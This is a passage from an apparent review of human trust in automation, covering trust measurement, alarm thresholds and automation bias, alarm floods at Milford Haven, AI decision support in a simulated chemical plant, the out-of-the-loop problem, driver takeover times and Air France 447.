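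The coefficients describe the data better than they explain it. In the pessimistic group, $B$ was negative in both good and bad periods, which taken literally means that finding survivors faster reduced trust. People also changed between sessions. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the group model's largest error in a second session was smaller than that of models fitted to each individual's first session. A plant might therefore predict an operator's trust better with a model of similar operators than with one fitted to that operator's behaviour on an earlier day.

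### Measuring trust

All of these experiments measured trust by asking participants to report it, and the answers depend on which question is asked. Yang and colleagues used three scales with the same participants: a slider after each trial and two questionnaires at the end.

| Reliability of the aid | Slider after the last trial | 12-item questionnaire | 8-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
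| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

Trust was 17 points higher on the slider for the 80 percent reliable aid than for the 70 percent reliable one, but only about 3 points higher on the questionnaires. Part of the gap may be chance, because different people used each version of the aid. But the questions also differ, with the 8-item questionnaire covering whether the aid is predictable and would work in other situations. The 12-item questionnaire covers whether the aid is deceptive or underhanded, and an aid can become more accurate without those ratings changing.

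These scores don't measure reliability as a percentage, so a trust rating of 74 for an aid that is right 80 percent of the time doesn't prove that people trust it too little. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to make questionnaire scores easier to interpret. In online surveys, 938 people watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or payments, filled in a trust questionnaire and chose one of seven descriptions, from complete trust to complete distrust. The scores could not reliably separate all seven, so the researchers merged the descriptions into four categories. They treat complete trust as a possible warning sign and caution that scores depend heavily on context.

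Asking operators how much they trust automation interrupts their work, as asking about workload does. Williams and colleagues' simulation paused if a participant had not reported on their trust for 45 seconds, which would be intolerable in a control room. Researchers can instead infer trust from behaviour, such as how often operators check the automation. John Lee found that operators monitored untrusted controllers more often. But people also check because a reading is changing or a procedure requires it. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers plotted the ship's position every hour and would have scored well on a count of checks, although every check used the same faulty GPS.

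Overrides are easy to count from a plant's records, but they reflect operators' confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the automation. Some operators also take manual control to learn how the process responds. Eye trackers record where operators look without interrupting their work, but not what they conclude. A long look at the pressure trend could mean the operator is suspicious, or just that the trend is hard to read.

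These measures give conflicting results partly because they record different stages in the process from belief to action. If an operator's trust rating falls after a fault but the controller stays on, both measurements may be correct.

### What influences trust most

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, a 2026 modelling paper, summarises a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues (2021) that combined 142 studies with 7,458 participants. The table gives each influence's average correlation with trust in robots. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in trust associated with that influence.

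| Influence | Correlation with trust | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance | 0.60 | 36% |
| The operator's ability | 0.27 | 7% |
| Team factors | 0.27 | 7% |
| Individual characteristics, such as a general tendency to trust | 0.22 | 5% |
| The task | 0.17 | 3% |

Performance clearly ranks first, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.65. The order of the rest is less certain. For example, the interval for team factors, 0.15 to 0.38, overlaps the one for the task.

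The ranking also depends on how much each influence varied in the experiments. Laboratory studies often compare good automation with automation that fails every few minutes. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, each extra percentage point of reliability went with about 1.3 more points of trust on the slider. If that held in a refinery, trust in two controllers that work 99.8 and 99.9 percent of the time would differ by about a tenth of a point. Most of the differences in trust between refinery operators would then have to come from influences lower in the table or missing from it.

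### Does trust predict behaviour?

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both how much people trusted automation and how much they depended on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. They add that researchers have sometimes conflated trust and dependence.

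Lee and See cite a 1993 study in which people took a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation and then monitored a system whose reliability was constant but imperfect. Those who scored high on trust caught 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low. A company that rejected high scorers to avoid hiring complacent operators might therefore have rejected the better monitors.

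The main reply is that a low correlation across people is what the self-confidence rule would predict. Consider three invented operators who all follow the rule exactly:

| Operator | Trust | Self-confidence | Control mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | Automatic |
| B | 70 | 80 | Manual |
| C | 80 | 90 | Manual |

A, the least trusting of the three, is the only one who uses the automation. But if a fault reduced A's trust to 45, A would switch to manual too. Trust can therefore influence what each person does, even though it doesn't predict which person will rely on automation most. Lee and See likewise hold that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

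John Lee's experiments, which followed the same people over time, support the reply. A model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of automation. This is much better than a low correlation, but it is not all due to trust, because the model includes individual biases and time-series models of this kind usually also use past behaviour to predict the next choice.

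Jieun Lee's replication found a correlation of only 0.31 between trust in the pump and time spent on automatic control. Three of the nine operators used only manual control and three used only automatic, so for these six, changes in trust could not have affected their choice of control.

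## Responding to alarms and advice

An operator can choose to leave a pump on automatic for a whole shift, but an alarm calls for a decision within minutes, often while the operator is busy with something else. The operator has to judge whether this particular alarm is true. The odds depend on where an engineer set the threshold and, more than most people expect, on how rare the fault is.

### Thresholds and rare faults

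An alarm turns a continuous measurement into a yes or a no. Suppose a program at the steam console looks for failing pressure sensors. At each check it works out a suspicion score, based on how little the reading wavers and how badly it fits the fuel and steam flows, and it sounds an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Healthy sensors sometimes score high and failing ones sometimes score low, so there are four possible outcomes:

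| | Sensor failing | Sensor healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

Now suppose that the sensor is failing in 1 percent of checks, that the alarm catches 95 percent of failures, and that it sounds falsely in 5 percent of checks on a healthy sensor. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

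In 10,000 checks there are 100 failures, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off falsely in 5 percent of the 9,900 checks on a healthy sensor, which adds 495 false alarms. So the program is right in 95 percent of checks, but 83 percent of its alarms are false.

A higher threshold makes alarms more believable but misses more failures. The next table assumes that the scores of healthy and failing sensors follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the lowest threshold gives the figures above.

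| Threshold | Failures caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 10,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Middle | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| High | 58 | 10 | 85% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 12 more failures but raises 396 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than 33 times as much harm as a false alarm. It probably does when a missed failure could lead to a burst pipe. Only a better detector, such as one that also reads a separate gauge, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

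The sum leaves out how false alarms affect the operator's response to the next alarm. In a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common reason operators neglect it. They add that this often happens because nobody considered how rare the condition was when setting the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

An operator shouldn't ignore an alarm merely because it is probably false. If 16 percent of alarms are true, checking every one is worthwhile when an unnoticed failure would be more than about six times as bad as the disruption of a check. People tend instead to match their response rate to how often the alarm has been right. About nine in ten participants did so in an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995). An operator who did this at the steam console, and could not tell true alarms from false ones, would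 act on only 15 of the 100 failures.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

The same program is far more trustworthy when it raises no alarm. Of 9,410 checks without an alarm, only 5 miss a failing sensor. A sensible operator would therefore be more wary of its alarms than of its silence. A single rating of trust in the program could not express this difference.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance from reliance on silence in papers published in 2001 and 2004. Compliance is acting when the automation gives a warning or a recommendation. Reliance on silence, which Meyer calls reliance, is assuming that all is well because the automation has given neither. On this account, false alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance on silence.

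Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested how people respond to unreliable alarms in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Participants, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an alarm. When the alarm's errors were mostly false alarms, people handled system failures worse. When its errors were mostly missed failures, their other tasks suffered, presumably because they kept checking the gauges themselves. Dixon and Wickens concluded that responding to an alarm and relying on its silence were relatively independent.

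A year later, with McCarley, they qualified this. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a system. Misses seemed to affect only reliance on silence, but false alarms damaged both that reliance and the response to alarms, and hurt overall performance more. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) found a similar asymmetry in a visual search task. The quality of the alerts affected how people treated silence, but the reliability of silence had no effect on how they acted on alerts.

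One plausible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. Everyone in the room hears a false alarm, but the operator learns of a miss only by finding the fault some other way. After repeated false alarms, an operator may come to distrust the whole device, much as Muir and Moray's operators let their distrust of one pump function spread to the other.

False alarms don't always lead operators to ignore true ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. About 45 percent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They could see the traffic and judge each alert for themselves, whereas an operator whose only pressure gauge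 has stuck is less able to check a pressure alarm.

### The 70 percent estimate

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled about 20 studies and compared people's performance with and without an aid at different levels of reliability. The benefit fell to zero at a reliability of about 70 percent, and below that people did better without the aid.

This number isn't a sound pass mark, though designers sometimes use it as one. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so a conventional 95 percent interval runs from roughly 43 to 97 percent. It also depends on workload. Reliability affected performance more when people were busy, probably because busy people rely on a poor aid they don't have time to check, while people with time to spare can look at the raw data and disregard the aid.

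Reliability in this sense is not very informative when faults are rare. The sensor alarm is right in 95 percent of checks, well above the threshold, yet five in six of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be right in 99 percent of checks, because only 1 percent of checks involve a fault.

### Automation bias

Many modern aids sound an alarm and also identify the problem or recommend an action. With such aids, automation bias can take the form of omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the aid did not report, or commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice.

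In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how people respond when a computer misses an event or gives wrong advice. Eighty students flew a simple simulated flight in which they kept a marker on target and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. All the students could see the gauges, which were always correct. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those without it. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, the students followed the recommendation 65 percent of the time.

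These figures cover only the occasions when the aid was wrong, so they don't show that it did more harm than good overall. If people always respond to its correct prompts and catch 59 percent of the events it misses, they do better than the unaided group's 97 percent when the aid announces more than about 93 percent of events. This break-even point is well above 70 percent because the unaided students did so well that an aid could add little. For any aid, the break-even point depends on how well its users would do alone.

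Professional pilots made the same errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 pilots of computerised airliners in a flight simulator. Several times the automation failed to carry out an instruction properly, such as a change of altitude, and pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures even though the displays showed them. Later the computer reported an engine fire while the other engine indicators stayed normal, and every pilot who got the message shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there, so an investigator relying on their accounts would have wrongly concluded that they had cross-checked.

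Shutting down an engine after a fire warning is arguably reasonable, since waiting for confirmation can be fatal. The omission errors are harder to defend, and so are the errors in a study of icing by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), summarised in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for different responses. Pilots made more correct decisions than they did without an aid when the aid identified the ice correctly, but fewer when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid's mistakes did more harm when it also recommended a response than when it only named the type of ice.

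Manzey and colleagues' own work used a task closer to the steam console. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, where valves could block or leak and sensors could fail. An aid gave a diagnosis, which participants could check by opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds per click. In two earlier studies with this type of task, 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it, and people who had never seen the aid fail were the least thorough.

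This makes much of automation bias look like complacency, the habit of checking automation too rarely. But a minority opened all the necessary information and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of these people noticed the contradiction and discounted it, while others looked at the reading without taking it in. Requiring operators to open the relevant trend before approving a recommendation would therefore prevent only some of the errors.

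### Training, accountability and a second person

The obvious remedies have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tried several of them with students in two studies published in 2000.

| Measure | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Training about automation bias | No improvement | Fewer |
| Making people answerable for overall performance or accuracy | Fewer | Fewer |
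| Adding a second person | No improvement | No improvement |

The training result makes sense if the two errors have different causes. People who have been warned about bad advice can act on the warning when advice appears. Nothing prompts them before an omission error, so they would have to watch the gauges constantly to avoid one.

Accountability worked less well on professionals. In the 1998 experiment, telling pilots they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots describe themselves as accountable.

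The most awkward result is that a second person didn't help, since airlines and control rooms depend on colleagues to catch each other's mistakes. Mosier and colleagues (2001) repeated the test with professional two-person crews and again found that they did no better than pilots working alone. Two people looking at the same announcement from the same computer aren't two independent checks, and each may assume that the other has looked at the gauges.

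Seeing the aid fail seems to affect people more than being told it can fail. In the life-support experiments, a failure changed behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. A plant could arrange such failures in a training simulator, where a wrong diagnosis does no damage.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

The cases so far involve one alarm or one recommendation, but a serious upset can trigger hundreds of alarms at once. Industry guidance commonly defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

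On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government case note, staff shut down every unit but one. In the unit still running, an alarm for low liquid level led several valves to close. When the level recovered, one of them stayed shut, but the control room display showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in but could not get out, and over the next few hours it overfilled several columns and vessels.

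Operators eventually realised that something was wrong and sent the excess to the flare, the tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas. According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, the flare system could not handle that much, and a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, and rebuilding cost about £48 million. The plant was lightly staffed because it was a Sunday.

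In its full 1997 investigation report, the Health and Safety Executive counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. Two operators had to deal with them. Even if they had divided the alarms perfectly and spent only ten seconds on each, they would have got through only 132. The alarm priorities were little help because about 87 percent of the plant's 2,040 alarms were high priority.

Unlike false alarms, most of the alarms in a flood may be true, since a single blocked outlet can push a dozen levels, pressures and temperatures past their limits. Raising the thresholds then only delays the flood. The operators did not know the common cause of the alarms. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process among the problems, along with the excessive number of alarms. A display that compared the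 liquid entering each vessel with the liquid leaving it could have exposed the shut valve hours earlier, whatever the valve's own indicator showed.

IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94* concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor. This is sound advice for the design stage but hard to apply during an upset, when alarms that normally seldom sound all go off at once. The other approach is to help the operator sort them.

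### The Turin and Dublin experiments

Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Turin and Technological University Dublin have compared ways of doing this. Ninety-two volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They worked in four groups with increasing amounts of support (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). The plant had 80 alarms, and for three of the groups red, orange and yellow marked high, medium and low priority (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*).

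The fourth group also had an AI adviser. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built it from a network of probabilities based on the physics of the plant, not from a language model. The adviser looked for faults, forecast the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and recommended the actions with the lowest expected cost. A separately trained program chose exact settings, such as a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour, but the adviser used them only if they fell within the network's recommended range. Operators saw the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps.

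Everyone faced three faults. Two affected the pressure in the methanol tank and set off few alarms. The other disabled part of the cooling system and caused an alarm flood, during which the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague could make the repair on site. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long people took, on average, to switch the affected equipment to manual control:

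| Fault | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure controller | 276 s | 107 s |
| Nitrogen supply to the tank | 267 s | 63 s |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s |

The gains in the first two rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain in the alarm flood could well be. Part of the gain comes from earlier notice, because the adviser could detect a fault before the ordinary alarm sounded.

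Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared all four groups. With AI advice, people recovered faster from both tank faults and had fewer alarms to deal with. In the flood, the only significant difference between the group with advice and the otherwise identical group without it was that people with advice acknowledged more alarms. The paper also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of getting through the flood successfully, and they disagree:

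| Support | Estimate from a Bayesian network | Estimate from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, no alarm priorities | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, alarm priorities | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, alarm priorities | 36% | 43% |
| On-screen procedures, alarm priorities, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The AI group comes third in one column and first in the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice helped in the flood. The group without alarm priorities comes last in both models. In a direct comparison, it also failed more often than the group that differed only in having priorities (p = 0.034), but this was one of about 30 tests on the same two groups, and one or two of those would produce a result this strong by chance.

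Speed may also be a poor measure of performance. Reaction time did not help either model predict who would fail once the other measures were included. The number of alarms and the type of fault were the best predictors.

During each fault, the researchers asked participants what was happening, what they intended to do and what would change as a result. People with the AI advice scored clearly lower overall on these questions. Mietkiewicz and colleagues concluded that support can improve performance while reducing situation awareness, perhaps because operators learn more about a fault by working through the full procedure. The groups did not differ in how they rated their own awareness or in overall workload, although people with the advice felt less frustrated.

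The trade-off is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. According to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, people without the adviser had to say which alarm they should verify first and why, while people with it had to say what the decision support system was about. The group with the adviser also got its first question as early as the second minute, while the other group usually had until the sixth to form a picture of the fault. The lower scores with the adviser could reflect less awareness, less time or a different question, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

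The same paper reports that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the adviser only when time ran short. Some tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the adviser. During the flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none of them managed to.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and choose whether to see the AI's suggestions. This might protect operators' understanding of the process, but they would lose some of the early notice that made the adviser useful. With ten minutes between the steam alarm and the pipe's limit, an operator who spent six minutes diagnosing the problem alone would have only four left to act on the advice.

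## Taking back control

In the Turin and Dublin experiments, the adviser kept working while the plant malfunctioned. When the automation itself stops or goes wrong, the operator has to do its job and find out what happened. Operators can lose awareness and skill while supervising automation, which makes them slow or clumsy when taking over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Bainbridge's argument

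In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes how designers of process plants who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it cannot handle a situation. Bainbridge argues that automation takes away the practice and information needed for both jobs.

An experienced operator raising a boiler's steam pressure from 38 to 40 bar by hand moves the fuel valve a few times and the pressure settles smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. The finer parts of this skill, judging how far and when to move the valve, fade without use, so a veteran who has spent two years watching the controller may handle the valve like a beginner. The veteran also can't easily tell whether an odd response from the boiler comes from a fault or from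 their own clumsy correction.

Operators' knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a boiler behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

An operator who remembers how boilers work still needs to know what this boiler is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has been supervising automation and must act at once doesn't have that time, and with the stuck steam sensor has only four minutes.

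The operator also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong with the process, so routine actions may not work. The operator then has less skill and more to do than usual, although the job calls for the opposite.

The last part of the argument is that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with the computer's decision.

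Some of these steps are stronger than others. Bainbridge calls it "humanly impossible" to keep watching for unlikely faults, but Mackworth's watchers still caught about three quarters of the signals after their performance had declined. A person can also recognise some bad results without being able to calculate good ones. The steam operator can see from an independent gauge that 45 bar is too high, even though they could not make the controller's thousands of small corrections. The points about fading skill and missing information are harder to answer, because they apply even to an operator who notices the fault immediately.

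### What later authors add

In a 2017 review that borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch considers the problems unresolved and illustrates them with accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and his deputy entered unsuitable settings into the automatic navigation system, then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship making alarming turns, switched the system off and steered by hand. He did not know about the settings, and his corrections made the swings larger. The ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. This is close to the oscillation Bainbridge predicted, although the mate may have lacked the right training.

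Automation can also hide a fault until the handover. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may compensate for a failure so well that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered harder against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft fell into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control shortly before it would have hit the sea.

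Strauch also notes that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power have become less frequent. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument about what happens when automation cannot handle a situation, because automation can leave people worse prepared for rare failures and still prevent more accidents than it causes.

Hollnagel and Dekker accept Bainbridge's ironies and extend them to training, procedures and design. Their one reservation is that she did not explicitly address the assumption that automating one task leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Dekker and Woods also criticized this assumption, and Bainbridge came close to addressing it when she wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

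### Awareness after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of the argument in a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules, gave people different amounts of help and then failed. People who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions on their own. They also understood the situation less well, though they had perceived the basic information about as well as the others.

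Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. If so, showing the operator more data would not be enough.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into failing to notice a fault, failing to understand it, and losing manual skill. In one experiment he describes, participants moved a simulated robot arm. Some steered it entirely by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some let an autopilot follow the line. They had hours of practice and six correct trials. On the seventh, the system received the wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm into a table. Participants with the autopilot performed best in routine trials but worst on the seventh. The guidance line alone helped in routine work and did little harm when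 it was wrong.

An experiment lasting a few hours can test whether people notice and understand a failure, but it provides almost no evidence about skills that fade over years.

### How long drivers take

Cars offer much more data on takeover time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a phone or other device. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers.

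The average is short partly because many studies put an obstacle ahead of the car, which makes the takeover urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the car and about 6.1 for those who had been reading. At the test speed of about 113 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

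For safety, slow drivers matter more than the typical one. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping normally give the driver at least ten seconds after a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. Suppose takeover times have the medians above and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and that about two thirds of drivers take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median.

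| What the driver was doing | Median | Not in control after 10 s | Not in control after 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 4.6 s | 6% | 0.2% |
| Reading | 6.1 s | 16% | 0.9% |

Reading adds only 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time but almost triples the share of people who miss the ten-second limit. The exact shares depend on the assumed spread of takeover times and can't be calculated from an average alone.

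A driver who has taken the wheel may also not yet be in full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over. A log that recorded only the time of the switch to manual would miss most of that period.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The robot-arm results suggest that more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

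They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the measure rose with every step in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
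| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three averages were statistically significant, and the last narrowly missed significance. Because the method uses ranks, it doesn't show how much performance changed, so a delay of one second and a delay of one minute could get the same score.

Onnasch and colleagues also found that the trade-off was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure appears to rest on only two experiments, both from the same research group, so it is weak support for a general design rule.

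A trade-off between routine performance and harm from failures also does not by itself favour less automation. If automation fails on one task in 1,000, a higher degree of automation is still better overall unless the extra harm from a failure is more than 999 times the gain on a routine task. The harm from a burst steam pipe could easily exceed that, but the harm from a slightly late delivery would not.

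### The nuclear simulator studies

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, looked for the same trade-off in four studies that used realistic nuclear simulators. In an exploratory 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators falling out of the loop. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

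Two experiments from 2002 varied how much a computer helped with written procedures. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or the response to failures. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the computer.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report the stronger test, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

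Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including several of the people behind the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the failure in the experiment was in the plant, not the automation. A valve failed to close while the computerised procedures kept working. A helpful system that keeps working might well improve the response to a stuck valve, just as the Turin and Dublin adviser sped up the response to two of its three faults.

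That objection is sound for the theory but carries less weight for design, because operators often deal with broken pumps and valves while their automation works correctly, and designers need to know how more automation affects that work too. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad, and that both kinds limit what models of human performance can explain.

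Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of awareness. Operators had to say how important various readings were, not what the readings currently showed. An operator can know that the position of a relief valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the measure had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. This suggests that it measures something relevant, but not necessarily the up-to-date knowledge an operator needs to take over.

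The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern. Wickens and colleagues say Jamieson and Skraaning gave this result too little weight. The result deserves some weight, but confidence often doesn't match performance, as with the drivers who felt most in control but reacted more slowly.

### Why the results might differ

The small sample can explain why the experiment found no effect on performance. Each of the eight crews worked with every degree of automation. In a standard comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. A difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which would usually count as large, would go undetected about half the time. The result therefore does not rule out the trade-off. Sample size is a less convincing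 explanation for the rise in awareness, so the choice of measure matters more there.

The tasks also differed. A crew following a written procedure has some time to think between steps. Steering a robot arm requires continuous corrections, and a person who has not been following the arm's movement has little time to catch up. A crew relieved of clerical work by computerised procedures may also have more attention for the plant, unless other work takes it up.

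Expertise could help too, since licensed crews know their plant and practise handling faults in simulators. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning therefore looked separately at the four studies that did not rely on students. They found little evidence in them that more automation had predictable effects on performance, awareness or workload.

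But one of those four was Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, in which wrong advice harmed professional pilots' decisions more at the higher degree of automation. The table Jamieson and Skraaning use has no entry for this result, because the meta-analysis counted performance during failures only when the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. The pilots' results support the lumberjack effect for automation that stays on but gives bad advice.

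Another experiment that Wickens describes used 48 people with air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to prevent collisions, then gave advice that would have created a new conflict. Participants performed clearly worse at this first failure, but a display of the aircraft's altitudes made the drop in performance much smaller. Experienced people can therefore still perform worse when automation fails unexpectedly. The experiment did not include a failure at a lower degree of automation, so it cannot show whether more automation made the drop larger.

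The evidence supports the trade-off well for fairly simple tasks in which the automation itself fails, but it doesn't settle whether the trade-off holds for experienced crews in control rooms. A convincing test would need many more crews, a computer that sometimes gives wrong instructions, and questions asking the crews about the current state of the plant.

### Air France 447

The argument over what counts as an automation failure also applies to Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, because it no longer had reliable speed data. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

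The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier. The two co-pilots had been supervising a stable flight at 35,000 feet, and now one of them had to fly by hand, at night and without a reliable speed reading.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | The co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls, and soon pulls the nose up |
| 0:46 | A stall warning begins to sound almost continuously |
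| About 1:35 | The captain returns |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until its wings could no longer support it. Speed readings had returned on all the displays after about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The crew needed to lower the nose to recover, but they never clearly identified the stall.

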